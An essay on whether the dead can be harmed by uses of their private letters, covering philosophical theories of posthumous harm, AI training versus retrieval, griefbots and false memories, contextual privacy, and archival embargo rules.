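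George Pitcher proposed in 1984 that the victim of a wrong done to the dead is the person who was once alive. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) explains the view with Pitcher's example of the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. Suppose William had a genetic condition that made an early death certain, and Berkeley had died first. Pitcher thought Berkeley would still have had the misfortune, throughout his years as a father, of having a son who was going to die young.

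Applied to Kafka, the argument runs as follows:

1. In 1922, Kafka wants his papers burned.
2. After his death, Brod publishes them.
3. Brod's act makes it true that Kafka's wish in 1922 was one that would go unfulfilled.
4. Having such a wish go unfulfilled is bad for a person at the time when the person has it.
5. Kafka was therefore worse off in 1922.

This view answers the puzzle about timing by placing the harm within Kafka's life. Its defenders deny that it lets the future change the past, though it may seem to. Heathwood gives the example of Mia, who declares today's cigarette her last. If she smokes again in five years, today's cigarette will turn out not to have been her last, but the later cigarette does not cause anything to happen today.

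Hauskeller objects that if it was already true in 1922 that Brod would publish, then Brod could not have done otherwise. He adds that nobody's life would ever be complete. An author's life would become worse if his masterpiece were destroyed after his death, better if a copy were found 200 years later, and worse again if the world forgot him. Heathwood replies to the first objection that Pitcher's defenders could say the wish became frustrated only when Brod acted. Even then, nothing Brod did would have caused an event in 1922.

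Step 4 is more vulnerable. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he has lost interest by then, he seems no worse off for staying at home. The dead, likewise, no longer have the wishes they had when alive. Defenders answer that the boy probably wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty, while nobody puts that condition on a wish about their own funeral. But even if the boy had insisted on the ride whatever his later feelings, it would still seem odd to say that missing it harmed him.

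Another possible answer is that missing the ride does harm him, but the harm lies in the past, and people rightly care less about past harms than future ones. That would save the theory, but Brod could then have ignored the harm to Kafka for the same reason. Heathwood notes that this may not follow, since other people might have to take past harms more seriously than the victim does.

Because people often keep letters for decades, changes in the writer's wishes are a practical problem. A woman who at twenty begged a friend to burn her letters may no longer care at sixty. Munch, a philosopher at Aarhus University, assumes that we should respect the privacy of the dead and argues that we sometimes owe the same respect to our own past selves. If so, the older woman's indifference might not fully settle what others may do with her letters.

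On Pitcher's view, whether a machine reader wrongs a dead writer depends on whether the writer's wishes excluded it. Kafka wanted his papers destroyed, so any use of them frustrates his wish. A man who only wanted to hide his debts from his parents loses nothing if a model trains on his letters and never mentions the debts. Most people who died before the 2020s had no wishes about language models. Some had a general wish to keep their letters between themselves and the recipients, and training could frustrate that. Others never thought about later readers, and Pitcher's account gives them little protection.

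### The sceptics and the deathbed promise

*The interests of the dead* quotes the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who wrote in 1981 that "nothing happens to the dead." Partridge thought that interests end when their owner does, because an interest needs someone to have it. He agreed with Feinberg that either both dead victims and unaffected living ones can be harmed, or neither can, and he concluded that a lie that never affects a living person does not harm that person. He suggested that such cases feel harmful partly because we find it hard to believe that the lie will never get back to its victim, and partly because we know about the lie when the victim does not.

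In 1987, Joan Callahan, who also held that harm must affect someone's experience, raised a problem about blame. If Brod's act harmed Kafka in 1922, Brod seems to have deserved blame in 1922, before he acted. Heathwood cites the philosopher Raymond Belliotti's reply that blame can begin with the act even if the harm came earlier. That seems right to the extent that blame concerns what someone has done.

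In his 2012 book *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, James Stacey Taylor denies that the living can harm or wrong the dead. He summarises this position, which he calls full-blooded Epicureanism, in a paper of the same title. According to Olick's 2013 review of the book, Taylor accepts that later events can change how we describe a dead person, as when evidence emerges that he was a murderer. But Taylor argues that harm involves an effect on someone's well-being, and that new evidence cannot affect the well-being of the dead.

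Taylor explains contrary intuitions by distinguishing harm to a person, which makes that person's experiences worse, from harm for a person, which defeats something the person valued. Publishing Kafka's papers could be a harm for Kafka but not to him. Olick wonders whether the distinction matters. If defeating someone's most important projects matters morally, it may not matter much whether we call it harm.

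Another sceptic, Walter Ott, argues in Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* that Pitcher defines harm too broadly, because a teacher who fairly gives a student a low grade also acts against the student's interests. Pitcher's defenders could accept that the grade harms the student but deny that the teacher does anything wrong. Someone who objects to training on letters would then have to show both that it harms the dead and that the harm is unjustified.

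The sceptics still have to explain why people should keep promises to the dead. Partridge used the example of Alfred Nobel, who left his fortune to fund prizes. Nobel could make that plan because he trusted later generations to respect his will. If his family had overturned it on the ground that he could no longer be harmed, they would have had less reason to trust that anyone would respect their own wills. The living therefore benefit from reliably keeping such promises, even though the dead gain nothing. Callahan pointed instead to the claims of heirs and to the worth of what the dead person wanted to achieve.

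Secret breaches are a problem for this explanation, because trust in the practice stays intact if nobody ever finds out. Partridge answered that we should judge the rule rather than the single breach, and that a society whose members quietly broke such promises whenever they could would be a worse one to live in. Training on private letters is a realistic example of a secret breach. Outsiders usually cannot tell what a model has trained on, so a company could break a promise of confidentiality with little risk that the public would lose trust.

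For Partridge, the question about Brod is whether people would want friends to be free to ignore requests like Kafka's. Brod refused early, which gave Kafka a fair chance to choose someone else, so the refusal did little damage to the practice of keeping promises. Under Taylor's approach, Brod could weigh Kafka's notes against the value of the novels. A developer who gets letters by promising to keep them closed does not have Brod's excuse for training on them.

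Hauskeller agrees with the sceptics that the dead cannot be harmed, but he thinks they can be wronged. He compares harming to kicking, which requires the victim to be there, and wronging to remembering or slandering, which people can do to someone who no longer exists. This fits ordinary opinion well, because we can say that a daughter wrongs her dead father by breaking her promise to him without having to find a moment when he suffers. The view does not settle what people owe the dead when they have promised nothing, and most developers never promised a letter writer anything.

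### Digital remains and dignity

Some newer theories deal specifically with data. Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi regard the data people leave behind as an informational body, part of who they were and not just inherited property. They modeled their 2018 proposal for regulating digital afterlife companies on the ethics of archaeological museums. Curators owe human remains respect even when no relatives survive to demand it, and Öhman and Floridi argued that companies likewise should not treat digital remains merely as a way to make money.

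One of their concerns is that companies can profit from changing those remains. *No Peace After Death?* (Ciani Sciolla and Pagallo, 2025) explains how this can happen with memorial chatbots. When a person's messages are too few to build a personality, a system may fill the gaps with data from other people. The bot can then express opinions the dead person never held.

The dignity view covers people who left no instructions better than Pitcher's view does. It also draws attention to how people use the material. In Kafka's case, it could support a complaint about Brod's editing, since Brod arranged the unfinished chapters of *The Trial* and cut passages from the diaries. What the view implies about burning is less clear. Destroying someone's informational body sounds like an outrage, but so does keeping it against their instructions, and cremation shows that destroying remains can respect a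 person's wishes.

A griefbot that invents opinions for a dead person is the clearest indignity among AI uses, especially if a company makes it flatter customers or sell them things. A retrieval system that quotes letters accurately does not change their words. Pretraining also leaves the original letters unaltered, but it uses them as raw material, often for profit, with no regard for who wrote them. Someone who thinks profit alone should never justify using digital remains could object to this even if no user ever sees any of the text.

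However, the dignity view still faces the Epicurean problem. The respect must be for the person, who no longer exists, because a folder of messages has no dignity. Heathwood describes an older answer from Barbara Baum Levenbook, who holds that degradation is bad for people whether or not they mind or notice. She argues that abusing a corpse degrades the person whose corpse it is, just as sexually abusing a woman in a coma degrades the woman. The usual objection is that nothing can be good or bad for people unless it is connected to something they could care about.

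De Baets (2023), in *The posthumous dignity of dead persons*, accepts that only the living can benefit and harm each other, but holds that moral principles also cover the dead. On this view, dignity does not depend on harm, just as wronging does not for Hauskeller. Comparing letters to a body still needs support, because a corpse is a single object that nobody else had a share in, while a letter can exist in many copies and usually belongs to its recipient.

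### Autonomy after death

Edina Harbinja, a legal scholar, starts from autonomy, the right to make choices about one's own life. According to Royer's summary in *Post-Mortem Privacy 2.0* (2021), Harbinja argues that privacy protects autonomy and that people should be able to decide what happens to their private information at death, just as they decide who gets their property. J. C. Buitelaar develops a similar idea from informational self-determination, a principle of German constitutional law that lets people decide how others use information about them.

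Harbinja argues that if the dead's inability to suffer harm were a good reason to ignore their wishes about their data, it would also be a good reason to ignore their wills. Anyone who believes in wills therefore can't treat the lack of harm as decisive. But the argument doesn't show that autonomy outlasts death, since someone can support wills, as Partridge did, for their value to the living. A will also usually gives something to a living person, who can insist on receiving it, while a request to keep letters closed may leave nobody with a reason to enforce it.

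Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, gives a reason to limit the control of the dead. He imagines a country in which people can leave a perpetual vote in their wills for a party or cause of their choice. This would be unacceptable, because the dead do not have to live with the results of elections and cannot learn anything new. Similarly, a woman who closed her letters forever in 1985 could not have considered that a model might one day find evidence of an inherited disease in them. But keeping letters closed usually harms other people much less than a perpetual vote would, so Lam's argument supports exceptions and time limits better than it supports ignoring her instructions.

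On the question of harm, the autonomy view by itself adds little to Pitcher, because both rely on what people wanted while they were alive. It is more practical, though, because it depends on whether a person made and recorded a decision, which is easier to find out than whether they still held a wish when they died. By that test, Kafka's notes count strongly in favor of burning his papers, and no machine should have processed them either. For someone who recorded nothing, the view needs a further rule about consent to settle whether silence means yes or no.

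### When the only reader is a machine

Suppose a model trains on a love letter but never reproduces any of it or reveals anything about the couple. No human reads the letter at any stage. Whether the writer has lost any privacy depends on what privacy is, and philosophers have two main answers.

On the access view, people lose privacy only when someone learns something private about them. Kevin Macnish, who defends this view, describes leaving a diary in a café and later finding it with a stranger who has not opened it. The owner was frightened but lost no privacy. On the control view, classically stated in Alan Westin's 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom*, privacy is the ability to decide who gets information about oneself and what they do with it. The diary's owner lost that control while the stranger had the diary, and so lost privacy even though the stranger never opened it.

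Kafka asked Brod in a note to leave his papers unread and to burn them. The first request concerns access, and the second would prevent anyone else from deciding what happens to the papers.

| What happens to a letter its writer wanted kept private | Access view | Control view |
|---|---|---|
| An archive keeps it in a closed box | No loss | No loss |
| A developer's staff read it while preparing the data | Loss | Loss |
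| A model trains on it and never reveals anything from it | No loss, but some risk | Loss, and very hard to reverse |
| A retrieval system indexes it, but nobody searches | No loss, but more risk | Loss, but the holder can delete the letter |
| A user reads an accurate summary of it | Loss | Loss |

On the access view, training alone seems harmless if the model does not count as someone who learns the letters' contents. Software that adjusts weights to predict words is not obviously a reader in that sense. Training still creates a risk, because a later user may extract a passage or draw a correct conclusion from the model's answer, and privacy is lost at that point. That risk lasts as long as copies of the model do.

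The control view explains why some people object even when the system never reproduces a passage, since a company has still used the letter for a purpose the writer did not choose. But this view is hard to apply to the dead, who cannot control anything. If control requires a living person who can say yes or no, the dead have already lost all their privacy, and training takes nothing more from them. To avoid that conclusion, the view's supporters have to count instructions that people gave while alive as control, which brings them back to Harbinja's extended autonomy. The access view avoids this difficulty because a secret can stay secret after its owner dies.

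Ciani Sciolla and Pagallo suggest another distinction, between privacy, which shields people from others' view, and data protection, which governs how organisations collect and use personal data and can apply even when nobody suffers harm. Training a model on a dead writer's letters, if it never reveals them, could then leave the writer's privacy intact and still be an improper use of the data. This is probably the most accurate description of what critics of such training object to. They would still have to say to whom the developer owes proper use once the writer is dead. Whether that person has any legal rights is a separate question.

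### What remains if nothing can harm the dead

Someone who doesn't believe the dead can be harmed still has reasons to be careful with their letters. Living correspondents and relatives can suffer when private matters come out. Living people also care about what will happen to their own messages after they die. The law review article *Postmortem Privacy* calls them "future-decedents". It finds stronger grounds for protection in their interests, those of bereaved relatives, and society's interest in respecting the dead than in any interests of the dead themselves.

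*I Owe It To Her* (Franchitti, 2026) treats many people's strong feeling that they owe something to a dead relative as the start of the philosophical problem. A sceptic can respect that feeling and even encourage it, because people who have it are more likely to keep their word when nobody is watching.

The most practical issue is whether promises made to the living are kept after they die. A woman who gives her letters to a library on condition that they stay closed for fifty years may do so only because she trusts the library. If libraries broke such agreements after donors died, later donors would have reason to burn their papers instead of donating them. Researchers would lose the letters, and so would anyone who hoped to train a model on them.

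Even people who doubt that the dead can be wronged have a reason to treat training and retrieval differently. If a library finds a donor's instruction ten years later, it can still remove her letters from a retrieval system, but probably not from a trained model. So nobody should promise to respect a donor's later wishes if they allow training in the meantime.

Taylor's approach to organ donation can also protect letters. He wants hospitals to record people's wishes and follow them unless there are good reasons not to. Olick doubts that a refusal would ever outweigh the chance to save a life with a transplant. But a single family's letters add almost nothing to a model that trains on trillions of words, so a recorded refusal should usually outweigh the benefit of training on them. A refusal carries less weight when the papers are as valuable as Kafka's, though scholars would cite that value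 to justify reading them even without AI.

The two camps disagree most about a case in which the writer asked for secrecy, no relatives or correspondents survive, and a company can train on the letters without anyone finding out. If Pitcher is right, the company harms the person who wrote them. Partridge could object only that people are better off in a society that forbids this, and Taylor might not object if the company had fairly considered the writer's request.

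## Which living people gain and which are harmed?

Whether or not anyone can wrong the dead, using their letters affects living people. The same search often helps one person and hurts another. So far, historians have seen the clearest benefits.

### Reading old letters

In 2026, Carter Church, an engineer at a US cybersecurity company, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Church gave the model a single blurry scan from a 1969 French army journal, and it transcribed the symbols and broke the code, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). Without digital tools the job could have taken weeks, the news agency AFP reported in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026). Church needed to know very little about codes or the period, and had Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online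 list of unsolved ciphers, check the result. Church said such letters lie unread because historians have more important problems to solve.

The letter lists troop positions, so it was official rather than private correspondence. But the method should work just as well on a coded love letter. Writers who relied on a code to keep a secret have probably lost that protection.

Other projects are much larger. At Notre-Dame in Paris, historians trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of the cathedral's medieval records, which would have taken several decades by hand. The Straits Times reports that the system gets between 88% and 94% of characters right. On a page of 2,000 characters, that means 120 to 240 errors. The text can still be searched, but one wrong letter may turn one family's surname into another's. A separate project is transcribing ten million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. Its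 leader, Daniel Stoekl Ben Ezra, hopes the result will reveal links between people and places, and calls it a "huge Facebook of the past".

Most of these gains do not depend on training a general model on the letters. Church put a scan into a prompt, and searching a collection of transcripts is retrieval. The Notre-Dame team did have to train a system to read the notaries' handwriting and abbreviations, but a project like this can keep its model private. The best argument for wider training is that a model trained on more old letters would probably read others more accurately. Tomokiyo expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data to help an AI system solve them.

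Families can use the same tools. A man who inherits his grandmother's letters in a script and language he cannot read can have a chatbot transcribe and translate them in an evening, then search for what she wrote about the brother who did not come back from the war. Relatives of someone who died suddenly might search the last months of messages for signs of illness or despair. These gains are plausible, but they are an inference from what the technology can do, not a finding about families who have tried it. Mistakes also matter more here, because a family may have no other source on how someone died.

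### The case for avatars in grief therapy

Some philosophers see a medical use for imitations of the dead. *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common model of grief in which mourners alternate between facing the loss and adapting to life without the person. Many mourners also keep up an inner relationship with the dead, which psychologists call a continuing bond, and hide it because they expect others to think it unhealthy.

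Therapists already work with people's bonds with the dead. In the empty chair exercise, a patient talks to the dead person as if they were in the room, then switches seats and answers as that person. Studies have found that this eases the symptoms of complicated grief. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that an avatar fine-tuned on the dead person's messages could supply the answers under a therapist's supervision. They also suggest that making the avatar could be a kind of art therapy, since the patient has to decide how the person spoke and which traits to keep.

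They take up five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Avatars interfere with natural grieving | Grieving people already take antidepressants, so what matters is whether the treatment works |
| Avatars deceive patients | Users typically know that they are engaged in make-believe, and an exercise that feels unreal does no good |
| Companies profit if patients become dependent | Drug companies have the same incentive, and the answer there is regulation |
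| The dead person may not have agreed | Actors also take liberties when they play the dead, and therapy is private |
| A therapist could play the dead person through deepfake video and keep more control | The patient would lose the creative work, and no therapist can match the detail in a person's own messages |

The comparison with drugs also supports the critics, because drug companies must run trials before doctors can prescribe their products. Nora Freya Lindemann argues in *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* that these bots can damage the well-being of the bereaved, and she wants developers to prove them safe and effective first. Hatherley and colleagues largely agree. They say that nobody yet has evidence showing whether avatars help or harm patients, and that current ones are not ready for clinical use.

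The evidence for the empty chair doesn't automatically apply to avatars either. In that exercise the patient supplies both sides of the conversation, while an avatar can say things that neither patient nor therapist expected. Christi Angel, a practising Christian, was using one to talk to her dead partner when it told her he was in hell. Users can also lose sight of the fact that the exercise is make-believe. While Rebecca Nolan was building a bot of her father, she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her hoped that if the bot worked she would not have to lose her mother as well.

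The reply about actors deals only with what people owe the dead. A mother's messages will also include what she wrote about her sister's troubles. Therapy may keep the patient's sessions private, but the sister has had no say in whether a company trains an avatar on those messages.

### What users of griefbots report

People already use griefbots outside clinics, without supervision. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users in China, whom they found through social media where people discuss mourning. Each had talked to a bot for at least a month. Twenty were women, nobody was older than 40, and half had made a bot of a grandparent. Most used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so they did not need a specialist company.

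Most users said the bot brought emotional relief. One woman used it after a friend brushed off her grief and told her to move on. Another felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the bot felt like being forgiven, although she knew it wasn't real. A third woman found that her vague memories of her grandmother grew stronger.

Users also shaped the version of the dead person they talked to. One left out anything that might shame the family. Another said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she did not want him to be like that. When a bot made mistakes, users corrected or excused them. One man attributed his bot's mistakes to his uncle's age.

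In the most troubling case, a woman showed an old photograph to the bot of her grandmother. The bot replied with a story about a windy day when the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this, and could not tell whether she had forgotten it or the bot had made it up.

The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the bots caused the relief. It also left out anyone who stopped using their bot within a month, and Li and Lan acknowledge that recruiting online may have attracted people who already liked new technology. Much of the material these users gave their bots came from their own memories. A bot trained on hundreds of real letters might invent less about the events in them, but it would still have to invent an answer if asked about a photograph that the letters don't mention.

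### False memories

In November 2026, the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward published a paper on what she calls mnemonic distortion, in which a bot's false statements about a dead person become part of the user's memory of that person. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) quotes the paper at length. Ward accepts that people always reconstruct their memories, and that a brother's version of events can also change how his sister remembers their father. A griefbot adds a particular danger because it presents real phrases, reasonable guesses and inventions in the same voice.

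Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well, to which someone has added invented passages without marking them. Because the familiar parts are right, you believe the new ones too. The problem remains even if users want only a feeling of closeness, because if they ask a simulated father about today's news, they still come away with a belief about what he would have thought.

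Ward's argument is philosophical, but experiments on other uses of AI make the mechanism plausible. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a car accident involving a pedestrian and then read an AI summary of it. Those who read a misleading summary were significantly less likely to remember the accident correctly than those who read an accurate one. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a similar effect when a chatbot introduced small errors into a conversation. Memories of a grandmother, built up over twenty years, may be harder to change than memories of a short video. But a grandchild may want to believe a false detail about her, while the people who watched the video had little reason to want to believe one about a stranger's accident.

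Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study suggesting that a bot feels real because it fits emotionally, not because it gets everything right. In contrast, one participant in *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, an interview study, expected to find a bot "ridiculous" if it differed greatly from the person they remembered. But users will notice a mistake only if it concerns something they already know.

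Ward thinks the risk depends on how developers design the bot, and retrieval has a clear advantage here. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* describes HereAfter AI, a service that records people's stories about their lives and later plays them in response to relatives' questions. Such a system may play the wrong story, but it will not invent one. A family that has only letters could use a program that shows the matching passages with their dates and does not answer in the dead person's voice. They would lose the sense of a two-way conversation, which is much of what attracts people to griefbots.

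### Bots that the family did not want

The Washington Post reported that in October 2024, Drew Crecente received an online alert and found that someone had created a Character.AI chatbot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer. Her former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. Crecente had never asked for the bot, and the company removed it after Jennifer's uncle complained publicly.

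There is no sign that whoever made the bot had any of Jennifer Crecente's messages, so restricting the use of private correspondence would not have prevented it. Her name and picture were enough to hurt her family. Real messages would have made the imitation more convincing and probably more painful to find.

In China, fans made an avatar of the dead singer Qiao Renliang. Spitale and Germani (2025) report in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* that his parents were outraged and said the video "exposed scars". But other bereaved parents have made avatars of their children themselves. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, first used one privately to hear their son's voice again, and later let a journalist interview it as part of their campaign for gun control.

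Relatives can also disagree with each other, since a bot built from a dead relative's letters could comfort a son but distress his sister. Spitale and Germani warn that a young child who can still video-chat with a dead mother may not accept her death, and that meeting a bot of an abuser could retraumatise a survivor.

Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, sort the risks of such systems into four groups: mental health, reputation, security, and society and culture. A bot might keep a mourner from adjusting to the death, for example, or damage someone's reputation by revealing a secret or inventing one. A criminal might take over a bot, or question it for details that help with fraud. In the longer run, bots might change how living people relate to each other. Morris and Brubaker drew up this list to guide research, and it includes no estimate of how often these harms happen.

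### What correspondents expected

The people most exposed by a dead person's letters may be surviving correspondents who have no involvement with any bot. People who exchange confidential letters trust each other not to show them around. When one of them dies, the other still relies on that trust.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what goes wrong when someone violates people's expectations about how information is shared. Brown and colleagues, who apply the theory to language models, list five features of any flow of information: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on (the "transmission principle"). A change in any of these may change what people can reasonably expect.

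Suppose Ruth writes to her sister Clara, in confidence, that their brother Tom is drinking again. Clara could reasonably mention it to Tom's doctor but not to his employer. After Ruth dies, her son puts her sent mail into a searchable archive for the whole family, so Tom's children can now read about his drinking. If the son then lets a company train a public chatbot on the mail, anyone might learn about it, without being asked to keep it in confidence.

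Brown and colleagues argue that removing private details and using differential privacy both need clear boundaries, which ordinary writing lacks. For example, one employee's email in the Enron collection contains the Social Security number of his wife, who did not work there.

The number of people who know something is also an unreliable guide to whether it is private. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for a year before they published anything. If a model had been trained on their emails, the secret would have appeared many times in the training data and still been a secret. Similarly, a family may mention a cousin's breakdown in dozens of letters without intending outsiders to know.

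People who keep a secret still remember it, but judge whom they can tell. In 2022, Brown and colleagues thought language models were far from being able to do this. Current models can probably work out that a question about custody concerns a divorce, one of the examples Brown and colleagues gave. But a letter often does not show who already knows about the divorce, so even a model that understood the letter perfectly could not tell whether repeating the news would do harm. The 2025 survey *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* still concluded that most language models struggle to preserve privacy.

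Brown and colleagues' proposed rule, that developers should train only on text meant for the public, seems too strict for very old letters. The dispatch of 1809 was meant for one general, but it is hard to see whom Church harmed by reading it. The theory can allow for this because expectations change with time. As they point out, the Panama Papers findings eventually became public, while the names of the journalists' sources should stay secret more or less forever. The rule is more convincing for letters that mention living people, because everyone who downloads a model gets the same weights, whereas the holder of a retrieval store can let Clara read what Tom's children cannot.

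### Facts that are harmless one at a time

In 1860, Charles Dickens burned thousands of letters from the previous twenty years in a field behind his house at Gad's Hill. His children carried them out and argued with him to keep some. *What the Dickens* (Schafer, Briggs and colleagues, 2023) suggests that he was protecting Ellen Ternan, a young actress he was having an affair with. Newspapers had already printed a letter in which Dickens defended the honor of a woman he did not name.

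Schafer and colleagues suggest that Dickens feared what someone could piece together about Ellen Ternan from many letters. In their invented examples, a jeweller asks where to put the initials "E T" on a bracelet, one friend remarks on how captivated Dickens was at a performance of *The Frozen Deep*, and another praises a rising actress called Ellen Ternan. A fourth letter tells a funny story about a different actress in that play, who received a bracelet meant for her understudy with the same initials. Together these letters identify Ternan, though none would embarrass anyone alone. Repetition could also identify her, if many friends mentioned seeing Dickens at concerts and galleries with the same companion.

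This reading of Dickens's motives is a guess, since the evidence burned, but the problem is real. An archivist who checks 1,000 letters one at a time makes 1,000 decisions, but those letters form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. No archivist can check all these combinations, but a retrieval system can quickly find the few that bear on a question.

Parentage is one example. In one letter, a soldier mentions that he has been overseas without a break since March 1943. In another, his wife describes their daughter's birth in November 1944. Neither letter alone would concern an archivist, but anyone who compares the dates will conclude that the soldier was not the father. The daughter could still be alive. She might be glad to find out, especially if it explains an inherited disease, while her half-brothers might wish that nobody had asked. The conclusion could also be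 wrong if the soldier had a short leave that no surviving letter mentions.

People tend to overlook this kind of risk even for themselves. When Schafer and colleagues interviewed social media users, most described single leaks, such as an embarrassing photo that cost someone a job. They became much more aware of how details add up when asked to imagine a stranger writing a book about them. In later workshops, participants played people with a motive to investigate a fictional user. In one example, a photo showed a house number and the shape of a door key, and a map of the user's daily run revealed the street. Participants also found connections that the researchers had not planned. These exercises show that people can readily combine scattered details, but they did not measure how often anyone does this with the letters of the dead.

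Pretraining poses less of this risk, because a model probably retains too little of a letter that appears only once to connect its facts with others. The risk is greater with retrieval, and perhaps with a bot fine-tuned on a single family's mail. It also grows when a system searches several collections at once, because the jeweller's letters and the friend's may be in different archives, where the staff of each see no reason to withhold them.

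### Will people write less frankly, or burn more?

Dickens explained the bonfire in a letter to the actor William Macready, complaining of "improper uses made of confidential letters". He had burned letters from Tennyson, Thackeray, Wilkie Collins, Queen Victoria and many others. Schafer and colleagues conclude that weak protection for the dead can leave later generations with less to read. If Dickens had trusted people to use the letters properly after his death, he might have kept them.

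Dickens's own words are good evidence of why he burned letters, but it is much less certain that better protection would have changed his mind. Schafer and colleagues doubt that he would have trusted even a lawyer with Ternan's name. Other Victorians burned letters too, often enough for Collins to use it as a plot device, but many kept theirs. Dickens wished that every letter he had ever written had been on the fire, but ten years after his death his daughter and sister-in-law published two volumes of them.

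It is not yet known whether AI will have a similar effect. Someone who expects a company to train on her emails might write more guardedly, or delete them before she dies. But people already confide in chatbots even though the companies promise them little, which suggests that a distant risk to privacy doesn't change most people's habits. The effect would also be hard to detect, because nobody can count the letters people decided not to write. Archives could provide some evidence by recording whether donors withdraw papers, or ask for them to stay closed longer, after a library signs an agreement with an AI developer.

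If the prospect of AI use leads people to destroy letters, training probably gives them more reason to do so than retrieval does. A woman who worries about who might search her letters can ask a library to keep them closed until everyone mentioned in them has died. If she fears that someone will train an AI system on them anyway, burning them is the only sure protection. The letters she is most likely to burn, about illness, debt or love affairs, are also among those historians most want.

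AI could also help people destroy less of their correspondence. Everplans, a company that helps customers plan for their death, suggests appointing someone to delete embarrassing material afterwards, but the customer then has to tell that person the secrets. Schafer and colleagues would prefer a tool that finds the few items that are dangerous in combination, so that the owner can delete those and keep the rest. They doubted that software could judge the risk alone, since it depends on what the owner cares about. But a retrieval system running on the owner's computer could at least find every letter that hints at an affair, and the owner could then decide which to delete.

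## How long do archives keep private papers closed?

People who want to preserve their letters but do not want strangers to read them yet can give them to an archive on condition that it keeps them closed for a time. This period, called an embargo, may last ten years or a hundred, depending largely on whom it protects.

### What a deed of gift settles

Most private papers reach an archive as a gift from the writer, the recipient or an heir. *The Gift and the Deed* (Peterson, 1979) explains that a legal gift requires a clear offer, acceptance and delivery, and that it transfers title in the papers to the archive. The two sides normally record the gift in a contract called a deed of gift. According to the Society of American Archivists' *About Archives*, a guide for families, most archives refuse papers on loan because they can only afford to preserve what they own.

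A donor's deed should deal separately with ownership, copyright and access, since a donor who owns the physical letters often does not hold the copyright. A donor without the copyright can still ask the archive to keep the letters closed. *The Origins of Restrictions on Access To Personal Papers* (Geselbracht, 1986) traces such conditions to American manuscript libraries, which got possession of papers by letting donors keep control over who could read them.

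Many older collections have no deed of gift, according to the entry for *deed of gift* in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary. When the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared seven collections of photographs for its website, only three had a deed or other document transferring the copyright, according to a handout from the society. Without a deed, archivists have to rely on old correspondence with the library to learn what the donor intended, if anyone kept it.

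### Ways to set the date

The simplest embargo is a fixed term, such as 25 years from the date of the gift. It is easy to administer, but the papers open when it ends, regardless of who is still alive.

Other embargoes last until particular people die. The aviator Charles Lindbergh and his wife, the writer Anne Morrow Lindbergh, gave papers to Princeton in 1940 on condition that they stay sealed until both had died, and the papers opened in 2001. An agreement can also protect people other than the donor. CLIR's *Legal and Ethical Considerations for Providing Access to Born-Digital Collections*, a guide for libraries, cites the papers of the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia at Harvard. His files on a case stay closed until every other judge who took part in the case has died.

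Archivists cannot easily find out when a little-known person mentioned in a letter died, so UK archives generally assume that people live for 100 years. If a record does not give an adult's age, the Community Archives and Heritage Group's *Data Protection for Community Archives* (2026) advises assuming the person was 16 when the record was created. The record is then closed for 84 years, a common period for British government files. A child of unknown age is assumed to have been less than a year old.

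The National Archives in London calls its assumed lifetime of 100 years a convenient estimate that keeps the risk of unfair release low. It does not close all personal records for that long. In an older guide, the National Archives of Scotland assumed a lifetime of 75 years for an adult and 100 for a child.

The last method is to let the donor decide each request. *Access to Records and Donated Historical Materials* (2004), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, allows this for papers given to the US National Archives. A reader can ask staff to check whether the reasons for a closure still apply, and can appeal to a board if staff refuse. But the reader cannot appeal if the donor or the donor's representative has kept the right to decide. This gives a family a lot of control, and may keep a collection closed if nobody can find the representative.

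Under the same federal rules, the National Archives withholds highly personal details about a living person in medical, personnel and similar files if the details are not already public and concern events less than 75 years old. It may apply this restriction to donated papers even if the deed does not mention it.

For federal records closed on this ground, the rules also allow limited access for biomedical and social science research. Researchers must use the records only for the approved project and replace names with codes in their notes, and they may not contact anyone named in the files. Archivists check before publication that nobody can be identified from the results.

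### When one letter would open

Suppose a woman wrote to a friend in 1985 about a neighbor's son, born in 1980, who was being treated for epilepsy. She died in 2010, and the friend gave the letter to an archive in 2012.

| Rule | Calculation | The letter opens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years from the gift | 2012 + 25 | 2037 |
| 50 years after the writer's death | 2010 + 50 | 2060 |
| US federal rule on living people | 1985 + 75 | 2060 |
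| Presumed lifetime, birth year known | 1980 + 100 | 2080 |
| Presumed lifetime, child's age unknown | 1985 + 100 | 2085 |
| Donor's permission | none | when the donor agrees |

Under the presumed-lifetime rule, the letter stays closed until 2080, 70 years after the writer's death. The fixed term would let anyone read about the boy's epilepsy when he was 57. A term that runs from the writer's death protects him better here, but only by chance, because the date of her death is unrelated to how long he will live. If she had died in 1986, the letter would open in 2036.

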